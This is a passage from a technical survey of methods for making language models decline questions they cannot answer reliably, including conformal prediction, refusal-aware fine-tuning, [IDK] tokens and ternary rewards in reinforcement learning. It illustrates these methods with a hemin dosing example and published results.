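Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues avoid this problem by instead limiting wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. This share, shown in the last column of the table, never falls as the model answers more questions. They can therefore use conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn results on past examples into guarantees about the next one.

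Their system first asks the model for its most likely answer, then draws ten more answers with some randomness. The model itself judges how many of the ten match the first, and this count is the confidence score. The developer runs the same process on n calibration questions with known answers and picks the lowest threshold at which

(wrong answers given + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target. The added 1 treats the next question as if the model will get it wrong. The proof assumes that the calibration questions and the next one are exchangeable, which means that any order of them is equally likely. The next question is then no more likely to be a hard one than any of the others, and the chance that the system answers it wrongly is at most α.

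With the ten answers in the table as the calibration set and a target of 20%, the system can allow one error, since 2/11 is 18%, so it answers down to rank 6. With a target of 10%, it can allow no errors and answers only down to rank 3. With a target of 5%, it has to decline everything, because even zero errors gives 1/11, or 9%. In the experiments, the method declined every question when it had only 10 or 15 calibration questions and a 5% target.

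The researchers tested a 2023 Gemini Pro model on TriviaQA, which has trivia questions with short answers, and on Temporal Sequences, which has puzzles about when someone could have visited a place. They compared the probability the model gave to its answer with a refined match count, which averages over the model's uncertainty about the number of matches. The table shows the results with the largest calibration sets, 3,200 puzzles and 800 trivia questions. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

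| Questions | Target | Confidence score | Wrong, of all questions | Declined | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | matches | 3.5% | 33% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | probability | 3.8% | 61% | 10% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | matches | 7.1% | 65% | 20% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | probability | 6.2% | 54% | 14% |

The method met its target in every row, but a user could easily mistake the target for a limit on how often the system's answers are wrong. On TriviaQA, a system with a guaranteed "hallucination rate" of at most 10% was wrong in about a fifth of the answers it gave. A doctor who asks for a dose wants to know how often the system's doses are wrong. The guarantee does not limit that error rate, because a system can meet the target by declining most questions and answering many of the rest incorrectly.

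The simple match count did even worse on TriviaQA. With a 10% target and 300 or more calibration questions, it declined every question. Even when the system required all ten extra answers to match the first, its wrong answers must have exceeded 10% of all questions. No threshold on agreement can separate these confident errors, described earlier, from right answers, so the system can keep its guarantee only by answering nothing.

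The guarantee also depends on how accurately the answers are marked. For the puzzles, Gemini judged whether its own answers matched the reference answers, and a manual check found four mistakes in 100 judgments. The researchers calculated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points above the measured one, which is as large as the target error rate.

### Removing doubtful claims from a long answer

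A reply about hemin may contain a dozen claims, only one of them wrong, and withholding the whole reply would also withhold the correct ones. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove only the doubtful claims. GPT-4 writes an answer, splits it into claims and writes five alternative answers. The system scores each claim based on how many of the alternatives support it and deletes those that score below a threshold. GPT-4 then joins the remaining claims back into prose.

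To set the threshold, people mark every claim in a set of calibration answers as true or false. Suppose one answer states that hemin treats acute attacks (score 5), that doctors give it intravenously (5), that they give it once a day (4) and that the dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram (2). Only the dose is wrong, so any threshold above 2 removes the error. The developer finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim from each of the n calibration answers, sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 19 answers and α = 10%, this is the 18th lowest. If the next question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, there is at least a 90% chance that every claim left in its answer is correct.

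Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on 50 inputs from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in earlier labels by crowd-workers. Fewer than a third of GPT-4's short biographies were free of errors, but removing about half the claims raised that share to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers from 78% to 93%. For mathematics problems, removing about 10% of the steps raised the share by around 15 percentage points.

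A separate test split each dataset in half at random 1,000 times, set the threshold on one half and measured the share of fully correct answers on the other. On average this share was close to the target, but in a single split it typically differed from the average by about 9 percentage points. A developer has only one calibration set. If it contains just 25 inputs, a developer aiming for 80% fully correct answers might get 71%.

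An answer can also count as correct because the system has removed most of its claims. When the system removed every claim from a biography of a Colombian high jumper, the result was advice to use a search engine, which counts as correct. In the hemin example, a threshold of 3 removes the wrong dose and leaves three true statements that do not answer the doctor's question. The method is harder to apply to reasoning, because deleting an early step of a proof may leave later steps without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method to handle such dependencies.

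### Newer methods

Several newer methods limit the error rate among the answers given, which is the figure the doctor needs. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes one called COIN, which uses upper confidence bounds much as Geifman and El-Yaniv did. The paper's own method expresses the limit without a ratio. Z is 1 when the system gives a wrong answer, S is 1 when it gives any answer, and both are otherwise 0. The error rate among answers given is at most α when the average of Z − αS is zero or less.

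Another improvement is to choose a threshold on one set of questions and test it on another, so that a lucky choice cannot inflate the result. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) does this with two thresholds, one for the score on whether the question has an answer and one for the score on whether the draft is correct. The system replies only if both scores are high enough. In the reported comparison, the risk limits are 15% for unanswerable questions and 50% for wrong answers, and both hold together with 90% confidence. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the risk of a threshold chosen from calibration data as a separate statistical question.

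Error rates are still far too high for questions about doses. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) presents a method that guarantees both how often the model answers and how often its answers are right. Across six datasets, the method's answers were right 75.0% of the time on average, the best result among the methods compared. By the payoff rule, answers that are right 75% of the time only break even at L = 3.

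The proofs apply to any model, however new, because they depend only on its scores and errors. How much the model can still answer depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. In the SimpleQA experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 repeated two-thirds of its wrong answers, so a threshold based on agreement between two attempts would remove only about a third of its errors. A stricter target would require a better score or many more refusals.

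### Questions from a new domain

All these guarantees assume that future questions resemble the calibration set. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested what happens when they do not. They trained BERT, an early language model, to find answers in Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset, then tested it on a mixture of questions, half from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, which included news articles and trivia. The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right but only 18–48% on the other datasets.

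The model's confidence was lower on the unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to match its drop in accuracy. When it gave an answer a probability of 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% on the other datasets. At L = 1, these answers gain an average of 0.6 points each on SQuAD but lose 0.1 on the other datasets, so no single threshold on this probability suits both.

Kamath and colleagues tried to correct this with a calibrator, a small separate classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. Its inputs were the lengths of the passage and the answer and the model's top five probabilities. They trained one version on SQuAD alone and another on SQuAD plus a second dataset, which was never the unfamiliar dataset used in the test. The table shows how many questions each method could answer at a given selective accuracy, averaged over the 20 pairings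 of datasets.

| Method | Coverage at 80% selective accuracy | Coverage at 90% selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48% | 21% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD | 54% | 27% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and a second dataset | 56% | 29% |
| Perfect ranking | 75% | 67% |

Training the calibrator on some unfamiliar questions therefore helps, even if they come from the wrong domain, but it closes less than a third of the gap to a perfect ranking at 80%. The gains were larger when the second dataset was similar to the unfamiliar one. The calibrator had almost no advantage when the test questions all came from SQuAD or all from the other dataset. The difficulty came from mixing the two, and a general assistant faces a similar mixture when it gets a question about porphyria among thousands about recipes and homework.

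Later results for such add-ons were less encouraging. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (2022) tested existing methods on familiar, unfamiliar and deliberately misleading inputs, and none beat the model's own probability consistently and by a clear margin in all three settings. Both studies predate current assistants, whose training covers far more subjects, so the size of the effect may have changed, but the statistical problem remains. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes its thresholds on held-out questions, but explicitly claims no guarantee if later questions come from a different distribution.

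In medicine, the calibration set can differ from real use even when both cover the same subject. Exam questions are a convenient source of labelled examples, but doctors probably ask an assistant the questions they find hard, which may be hard for the model too. Labels also go out of date. If the calibration set still marks an old dose as correct, a model that gives that dose will look more reliable than it is.

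### Failure within one specialty

A system can meet its guaranteed error rate overall and still be unreliable on a specialist's questions, even when future questions match the calibration set exactly. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong, which meets a target of 5%. If 960 answers are about common topics, with 30 errors, and 40 are about rare metabolic diseases, with 20 errors, the error rate is about 3% for the common topics and 50% for the rare diseases. A doctor who treats porphyria couldn't tell this from the overall figure. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that factuality for one domain or user may differ significantly from the target.

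A threshold chosen mainly on common questions will probably let through too many errors on specialist ones. Models retain rare facts less well, and they may also be overconfident on unfamiliar material, as Kamath and colleagues found. Specialist questions make up only a small part of the calibration set, so these errors barely affect the choice of threshold.

The obvious remedy is to calibrate each specialty separately, which takes many labelled questions. Suppose a developer fixes a threshold in advance and wants to show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the answers above it are wrong. This requires 59 answers above the threshold with no errors, or 93 with one error. For a target of 1%, it requires 299 with no errors. Questions the model declines do not count towards these totals, so the developer has to write more questions than these, and someone who knows the specialty has to mark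 the answers. Even then, a low error rate for porphyria as a whole could hide a high error rate on doses. When the developer replaces the model, the answers and their confidence scores change, so the developer has to test the threshold again.

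## Teaching "I don't know" by example and with special tokens

Instead of applying a confidence threshold to the model's drafts, a developer can train the model to make the decision itself and reply "I don't know" on the first attempt. The simplest way is refusal-aware fine-tuning, which can stand alone or prepare a model for reinforcement learning. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a set of questions with known answers.
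2. Mark each of its answers as right or wrong.
3. Keep the correct answer as the training response where the model was right, and write "I don't know" where it was wrong.
4. Fine-tune the model on the questions and these responses.

The table shows the first three steps for five questions. The model gives its most probable answer to each question, then ten more answers sampled with some randomness. The last three columns show the training response under three rules: trust the most probable answer, count a question as known if at least 1 of the 10 samples is right, or require at least 9 to be right.

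| Question | Most probable answer | Right out of 10 | One answer | At least 1 of 10 | At least 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris (right) | 10 | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*? | Jane Austen (right) | 10 | Jane Austen | Jane Austen | Jane Austen |
| Is valproic acid safe in acute porphyria? | No (right) | 6 | No | No | I don't know |
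| Which KRAS variant does sotorasib target? | G12D (wrong) | 4 | I don't know | G12C | I don't know |
| What is the usual daily dose of hemin per kilogram? | 10 mg (wrong) | 0 | I don't know | I don't know | I don't know |

The rules give different results for the two questions in the middle. The model is right about valproic acid only 6 times in 10, but this counts as knowledge under the first rule. Choosing a rule sets the threshold for answering. A minimum accuracy of 1 in 10 suits a user for whom an error does a ninth as much harm as a right answer does good, and a minimum of 9 in 10 suits one for whom it does nine times as much. A developer can move an external threshold at any time, but changing one set by the rule requires retraining the model.

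### R-Tuning

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) used the first rule in *R-Tuning*, with one answer per question. They trained early LLaMA-type models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 5,575 factual questions from the ParaRel dataset and, separately, on 2,448 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects including law and computer science. One version of the training data replaces the answer to every question the model got wrong with an expression of ignorance. The other, which they preferred, keeps the correct answer in every response and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure". That version is closer to hedging than to declining, because the user still sees an answer unless the software withholds it.

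The table shows the replacement version on new questions from the same subjects. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Questions | Model size | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | Coverage with R-Tuning | Selective accuracy with R-Tuning | Accuracy with R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 13 billion | 66.5% | 44.0% | 87.1% | 38.3% |
| MMLU | 13 billion | 43.0% | 42.5% | 57.5% | 24.4% |
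| MMLU | 3 billion | 21.1% | 5.8% | 22.0% | 1.3% |

On ParaRel, the larger model's answers became much more reliable, but for every 100 questions it gave 28 fewer right answers as well as 28 fewer wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if an error does more harm than a right answer does good. The trade was better on MMLU, where it gave 19 fewer right answers and 39 fewer wrong ones. The smallest model did no better on MMLU than guessing among four options, with or without R-Tuning, because it had learned too little of the material to have more than a few reliable answers to select.

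The R-Tuned 13-billion-parameter model mostly answered questions that the original model already got right. Before any fine-tuning, the model got 41.5% of all the ParaRel questions right, but 78.5% of those that the R-Tuned version later answered.

The wording of the refusals was a weaker part of the design, because some of the 16 expressions, such as "It is impossible to know" and "There is no scientific evidence," imply that nobody has the answer. When asked where Hippolyte Le Bas died, a trained model replied that it was impossible to know, although the answer is Paris. A doctor who is told that there is no scientific evidence on the dose of hemin may stop looking for the dose. The training response should therefore say only that the model doesn't know.

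Zhang and colleagues also tried sorting questions by how much the model's ten answers to each one disagreed, without checking whether any were correct. They labelled the half with the most disagreement "I am unsure" for training. Models trained this way usually ranked right answers above wrong ones at least as well as models trained on questions sorted by correctness. The method could reduce the marking needed in specialist fields, but the training responses still contained the correct answers, and a question that the model gets wrong in the same way every time would be put in the "sure" half.

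### Alignment for Honesty

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, drew ten answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. They compared several ways of turning these answers into training data. "Absolute" uses the 1-in-10 rule. "Confidence" uses the same rule but begins each known answer by stating, in numbers or words, how sure the model should be. "Multisample" makes a separate training example from each of the ten answers, keeping the right ones and replacing the wrong ones with a refusal. The sotorasib question would appear four times with G12C and six times with "I don't know".

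The second column below shows the share of questions the model declined, among those it got right neither before nor after training. Over-abstention is the share of the questions the original model got right that the trained model declined. Accuracy includes replies that express doubt but contain the right answer. The original model's accuracy was 73.7%.

| Method | Declined, of questions it could not answer | Over-abstention | Accuracy |
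|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that permits refusal, no training | 34% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Absolute | 48% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence, in words | 59% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Multisample | 68% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

With every training method shown, the model declined more of the questions it could not answer than it did with the prompt, and with two of the three it also declined fewer questions that it could answer. Multisample was the most cautious, probably because it trains the model to tend to decline whenever it is right less than about half the time. A model trained on four answers and six refusals for one question should give refusal a higher probability. The Multisample model still gave wrong answers to about a third of the questions it could not answer. The training had little effect on other work such as summaries and creative writing, where GPT-4 rated the original model 8.62 out of 10 and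 the Multisample version 8.56.

### Why the labels must fit the model

Sorting questions separately for every model takes a lot of computation. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked a version of Google's PaLM 2 each question 170 times to find out which ones it could answer. They counted a fact as unknown only if the model never got it right. Their experiments show why skipping this step and training on the correct answer to every question can backfire.

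They fine-tuned the model on sets with different proportions of known and unknown facts, such as where places are. The model learned the unknown ones much more slowly. With half of each, accuracy on new questions was 43.0% when the researchers stopped training at its peak, at which point the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. It fell to 38.8% when they continued until the model had learned them all. Across all the mixtures, a simple formula fitted the results well:

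accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. Learning an unknown fact therefore did slightly more harm than learning a known one did good.

Training on unknown facts also made the model less accurate on facts it already had. After long training on unknown facts alone, it got only 56% of the questions in its best-known category right, compared with 96% when training stopped early. It also made more errors on kinds of question absent from the training set, such as who founded an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learns to give answers that have no basis in its knowledge. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that a model which has learned new facts becomes more likely to produce their answers in irrelevant contexts.

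The experiment used a single model, but Yang and colleagues saw something similar in Llama 2. They fine-tuned it on the correct answers to their 8,000 trivia questions, about a quarter of which it was very unlikely to have known. Its accuracy on 1,000 questions it had answered correctly before the fine-tuning fell to 87.7%.

Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". The model answered 58.7% of new questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, it gave about 7 fewer right answers and 35 fewer wrong ones than the best model from ordinary fine-tuning. With this change, longer training no longer made the model less accurate on the questions it answered, though the share it answered fell to 55.6%.

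In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) help explain why relabelling works. A model can't learn a rule that produces the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, so it reduces its training loss by learning what such answers usually look like. It then makes the same kind of blind guess on new unfamiliar questions. In one test on MMLU, they made B or C the right option for every unfamiliar training question, while the right options for familiar ones were spread evenly across A to D. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

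Their second test compared three models trained on trivia questions with different labels. The first, trained only on correct answers, gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The second, trained with "I don't know" as the label for unfamiliar examples, declined more often as questions became less familiar. The third had the same number of "I don't know" labels, placed without regard to familiarity, and it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate, which shows that the placement of the labels matters as well as their number.

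Labels made for a large model would be partly wrong in this way for a small one. Labels made for a model working from memory would also be partly wrong for an assistant that can look things up. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) extends refusal-aware training to models that receive retrieved documents, and bases each label on what the model can answer using both its own knowledge and the documents. If a retrieved guideline gives the hemin dose, the model should be trained to state the dose rather than say "I don't know".

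### Labels that go stale

Labels that fit the model at the start of training may not fit it at the end. R-Tuning's results suggest that this effect can be large. The 13-billion-parameter model got 41.5% of the ParaRel test questions right before fine-tuning and 66.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because it had learned what kind of answer the questions called for. But the "I don't know" labels were based on the earlier model, and the R-Tuned version attempted only 44% of the questions. So on at least 22 of every 100 questions, it declined when ordinary fine-tuning would have enabled it to answer correctly.

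Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that standard refusal-aware tuning cut accuracy from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions. To see how knowledge shifts during training, they fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on only the examples it already answered best, so that it learned no new facts. The model's score still improved on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had been below 0.5.

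Their method, CRaFT, uses this preliminary round to find the questions on which the model improves. It removes those questions from the "I don't know" set and then trains the original model on what is left. CRaFT therefore predicts which labels will become outdated instead of correcting them later, but it requires an extra round of training and testing.

### Learning the look of a question

Zhu and colleagues identify a second cause of over-abstention. A model may be able to give the correct dose of a common anticonvulsant but not of hemin, yet have almost identical internal representations of the two questions. When it is trained to answer the first with a number and the second with "I don't know", it may fail to distinguish them and decline both.

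CRaFT reduces such conflicts by also measuring how consistent the model's answers are. It trains on the most consistent right answers and the least consistent failures. This makes the two groups easier to separate, but it leaves out many of the errors the model repeats confidently, which users are least likely to notice. It also removes some of the pairs that look alike, which are arguably the best examples for teaching a model to attend to its knowledge rather than the form of the question.

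The opposite problem arises when the labels follow the form of the question too closely. If every training question about a drug dose has "I don't know" as its response, the model can learn to decline all dose questions, including those it could answer correctly. A model with this problem can still do well on tests. Yang and colleagues tested their Multisample model on 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which Llama 2 could not have known, and it declined 86% of them. It declined only 9% of 1,000 other questions, which the original model had answered correctly. They take such results as evidence that the model had not learned a shortcut. But questions about recent papers also look different from general-knowledge questions, so a model that relied on appearance could also have done well. A stricter test would use known and unknown questions of the same form, in a field that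 the training did not cover.

The options in a prompt can also influence refusals. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tests this with true-or-false questions that offer "Unknown" as a third option. It replaces "Unknown" with "I don't know" or a random word, such as "Cerulean", leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. If a model picks "Cerulean" about as often as it picked "Unknown", ignorance alone doesn't explain its earlier choices.

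### Declining part of an answer

These methods give each question a single label, which suits short answers. But with a single label, a long reply containing one wrong dose must be either kept with its error or discarded entirely. Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) label the parts of a reply separately in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*. HALT changes the training data so that the model leaves out doubtful parts itself, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto's method filters finished answers.

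First, the pretrained model writes a response after seeing four examples. A second model, or a simple rule, splits the response into fragments, such as single facts or steps of a calculation. Llama 3 405B then checks the fragments against a reference. HALT deletes the wrong fragments from a biography, where the facts are largely independent. In a mathematical solution, where each step depends on the last, it replaces everything from the first error onwards with "Unsure from here".

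The developer sets the level of caution with a number, α. The pretrained model writes several responses to each prompt, and HALT ranks them by accuracy. A low α selects one of the less accurate responses. This leaves fewer correct fragments to train on, so the model learns to attempt less. For a biography of Saint Daniel the Stylite, the training response at α = 0.4 gave only the date of his death. At 0.8, it also gave his approximate year of birth, his status as a saint and the date of his commemoration. As with the labelling rules above, each value of α needs its own training run.

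The preprint *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) reports that cautious training on biographies, mathematics, medicine and code together raised the share of correct fragments in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's answers from 51% to 87%. According to the abstract, the model kept 53% of the completeness of ordinary fine-tuning. Its absolute completeness was 25%, meaning that it supplied a quarter of what full answers needed.

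HALT's advantage over all-or-nothing refusal was clearest for code, where a single wrong line can cause the model to withhold a whole program. On a combined score for correctness and completeness, the 70-billion-parameter model got 0.41 with HALT and 0.19 with a method that either answers fully or declines. In medicine, HALT made little difference. It scored 0.81, compared with 0.80 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.82 for cutting a random number of fragments from the end of each response. But the score weights correctness and completeness equally, and a doctor would probably put correctness first.

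When facts are independent of each other, HALT also leaves no sign of what it has removed. The doctor might read that hemin treats acute attacks and that nurses give it intravenously, but not that the dose was left out because it was uncertain. A variant of HALT for mathematics, medicine and code keeps the doubtful fragments and marks them as uncertain. The variant retained about as much content as ordinary fine-tuning, and its unmarked parts were about as reliable as the output of standard HALT.

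### A token for "I don't know"

A model chooses each piece of text from a fixed vocabulary of tokens. In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) added a token called [IDK] and taught models to use it during further pretraining. Their method compares the model's prediction with the actual next token in ordinary text and, if the prediction is wrong, moves part of the training target to [IDK]. It needs no questions, labels or repeated answers.

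The size of that part is

λ = Π × (1 − p(correct token) / p(most probable token)),

where Π is a ceiling, set at ½. Suppose the text gives the dose of hemin as "3", and the model gives "3" a probability of 0.2 and "10" a probability of 0.6. Then λ = ½ × (1 − 0.2/0.6) = ⅓. Ordinary training would put the whole target on "3". Here "3" gets two-thirds and [IDK] one-third, and the loss is

−⅔ ln p("3") − ⅓ ln p([IDK]).

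If [IDK] has a probability of 0.01, the loss is 2.61. Shifting probability from "10" to [IDK] until [IDK] reaches 0.2 lowers the loss to 1.61. When the model's top prediction is correct, λ is 0, and the loss is −ln p(correct token) − ln(1 − p([IDK])). The second term penalizes any probability the model gives [IDK] in these cases.

Although the correct token always keeps at least half the target, [IDK] can become the most probable choice where the model cannot predict which number is right. This is because [IDK] receives a share of the target each time, while the correct token changes from one obscure fact to the next.

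Cohen and colleagues call λ the uncertainty factor, but it measures how much less probable the correct token is than the model's top choice. If the model gives "10" a probability of 0.9 and the correct answer, "3", only 0.01, λ is 0.49. If it spreads its probability almost evenly over many doses, λ is close to 0, even though the model is then about as uncertain as it can be. The training signal is therefore strongest for confident errors, which is useful, but weak for some clear cases of ignorance.

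The researchers trained Mistral 7B on a billion tokens in this way. The table compares it with the model before this training and with a version of semantic entropy, which samples several answers and gives one only if more than half of them have similar meanings.

| Test set | Original accuracy | [IDK]: accuracy | [IDK]: selective accuracy | Semantic entropy: accuracy | Semantic entropy: selective accuracy |
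|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52.0% | 52.0% | 72.5% | 52.5% | 68.5% |
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1% | 40.6% | 71.1% | 38.9% | 70.1% |
| PopQA | 35.5% | 20.5% | 78.1% | 20.4% | 68.7% |

On TriviaQA, the model became more reliable without losing right answers. On PopQA, it lost about 42% of its right answers, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the losses as small. Semantic entropy did nearly as well as the token on the first two sets without any training, but it needs several answers to each question instead of one.

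In a sample of 200 wrong responses from the trained Mistral model, 68.5% repeated the original model's mistake. Another 9% were to questions the original model had answered correctly.

This training can also fail. Without the ceiling and the extra penalty, the model learned to predict [IDK] almost everywhere. Even with them, the method failed in the two smallest models tested, with 70 and 160 million parameters, because the initial probability of [IDK] was so small that the computer rounded it to zero.

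Another problem is that the method trains the model to predict [IDK] even when the next word is hard to guess for reasons unrelated to knowledge. A sentence that begins "The doctor opened the" could continue with "door", "file" or "window", and a model that knows medicine well could still predict the wrong one. The model therefore partly learns where wording is unpredictable. When Cohen and colleagues tested it on summaries, they had to ignore the token because it was likely to appear somewhere in any long text. They suggest restricting the training to words such as names, where a wrong prediction is more likely to be a factual error.

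### Later tokens

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) puts the token at the end of the answer. Llama 3.2 3B answers each training question five times, with different examples in the prompt, and the share of right answers is the question's knowledge score. An example that the model always gets right has full weight in training, one that it gets right twice in five has half, and one that it never gets right has a sixth. The lower weights limit the harm that Gekhman and colleagues found from training on unknown facts. Examples with a score of zero keep the correct answer but end with an <IDK> token.

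The paper also describes SEAL, a 2025 method that moves part of the target to a refusal token whenever the model's top prediction is wrong, much like Cohen and colleagues' method. It argues that deciding token by token forces a trade-off between accuracy and refusal. When <IDK> comes at the end, the answer is already complete, so software can show it, hide it or add a warning.

On the medical questions of MedQA, the new method attached <IDK> to 22% of the model's right answers, compared with 75% for a version of R-Tuning that used the same token. That looks like a large improvement, but the model got fewer than one in five questions right, and the published figures imply the following for every 100 questions if software hides the flagged answers:

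| Method | Answers shown | Right | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning with <IDK> | 13 | 5 | 8 | −4 |
| Knowledge-weighted training | 55 | 15 | 40 | −26 |

A model trained with the new method withholds fewer correct answers mainly because it withholds fewer answers overall. R-Tuning gets a better net score than the new method, and a model that declined every question would score better than both.

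A developer can also train a model for honesty without adding special tokens to its vocabulary. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) points to evidence that retraining a whole model for honesty can make its answers worse. Its method instead trains a small set of added parameters and an extra output that gives a confidence score, much like the P(IK) predictor of Kadavath and colleagues.

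### What a token offers that a sentence does not

Software can recognise a special token without interpreting language, but written refusals are harder to detect. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) used a list of 17 opening tokens to identify them across ten models, and left out words such as "The" and "Based" because they can begin either an answer or a refusal. Some replies also start with an answer and then turn into a refusal, which a check of the first word will miss.

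Software can also read the probability of the [IDK] token when the model does not output it. Using the same model, a hospital could hide any answer for which [IDK] has a probability above 0.1, while a quiz app could set the threshold at 0.5. Fine-tuning on sentences does not provide this adjustable threshold. The developer still has to test each setting on held-out questions. In the 2026 method, software can also block the token and use the model as an ordinary assistant.

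However, the sentence is better for the person asking. A doctor deciding whether to call a pharmacist needs to know whether the model never learned the dose or nobody has established one, and a token cannot convey that difference.

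## Rewarding refusals in reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning teaches a model to copy "I don't know" on the questions a developer has labelled. In reinforcement learning, the developer instead sets the rewards for a right answer, a refusal and a wrong answer. These rewards depend on the model's current answers, so they do not go out of date as labels can. If training improves the model's knowledge of anticonvulsants, answering questions about them starts to earn more reward than refusing. The developer still has to choose the rewards well, and training does not always have the intended effect.

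### Why a two-valued reward teaches guessing

Most training of this kind gives one reward for a correct answer and a lower one for anything else, including a refusal, so guessing is the best policy. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect by training four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics and testing them on questions that have no answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% after, and the other models also became less likely to decline.

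The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, made for example by deleting a number the solver needs, and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The same model declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on school mathematics was 85%, compared with 90% after ordinary training. The smallest model barely changed when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable and needed about 30%. When half were unanswerable, one of the larger models lost about 10 points of accuracy on solvable problems.

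This remedy does little for gaps in a model's own knowledge, because a refusal on a solvable problem still earned 0, the same as a wrong answer. The hemin question has a known answer, so the reward would still favour a guess. The results also vary with the starting model. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, tried the same mixing on search agents, models that look things up over several steps before they answer. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, an agent that started as an ordinary chat model declined 52% of answerable test questions, while one that had first been fine-tuned on successful searches declined 2%.

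### One group of eight replies

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, gave refusals a reward of their own: 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The average of this ternary reward over a test is the net score. They trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that draws several replies to the same question and compares them with each other. Each reply gets an advantage:

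advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

GRPO makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It also penalizes the model for drifting far from its starting version.

Suppose the model writes eight replies to the hemin question. Two give the right dose, three say "I don't know" and three give a wrong dose.

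| Reply | Number | Two-valued reward | Advantage | Ternary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right dose | 2 | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.44 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.16 |
| Wrong dose | 3 | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −1.12 |

The two-valued reward discourages refusals exactly as much as wrong doses. The ternary reward slightly encourages refusals, because the wrong doses outnumber the right ones and pull the group's average below 0. On an easier question, with four right answers, three refusals and one wrong answer, the average is above 0, so a refusal has an advantage of −0.54. The ternary reward therefore encourages refusal on questions the model mostly gets wrong and discourages it on those it mostly gets right.

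The difference is largest when no reply is right. If three replies are refusals and five give wrong doses, every reply gets −1 under the two-valued reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Under the ternary reward, the refusals get an advantage of +1.29 and the wrong doses get −0.77.

Wei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table shows its results on CRAG test questions, first from memory and then with retrieved documents. "Wrong" is the share of all questions the model answered incorrectly, which Wei and colleagues call the "hallucination rate". The model declined the questions not counted as correct or wrong.

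| Setting | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | None | 40% | 45% | 15% | −4 |
| From memory | R-Tuning | 26% | 40% | 35% | −14 |
| From memory | Two-valued reward | **43%** | 57% | 0% | −14 |
| From memory | Ternary reward | 39% | **16%** | 45% | **+22** |
| With documents | None | 49% | 44% | 8% | +5 |
| With documents | R-Tuning | 48% | 33% | 19% | +15 |
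| With documents | Two-valued reward | **60%** | 40% | 0% | +21 |
| With documents | Ternary reward | 57% | **19%** | 24% | **+37** |

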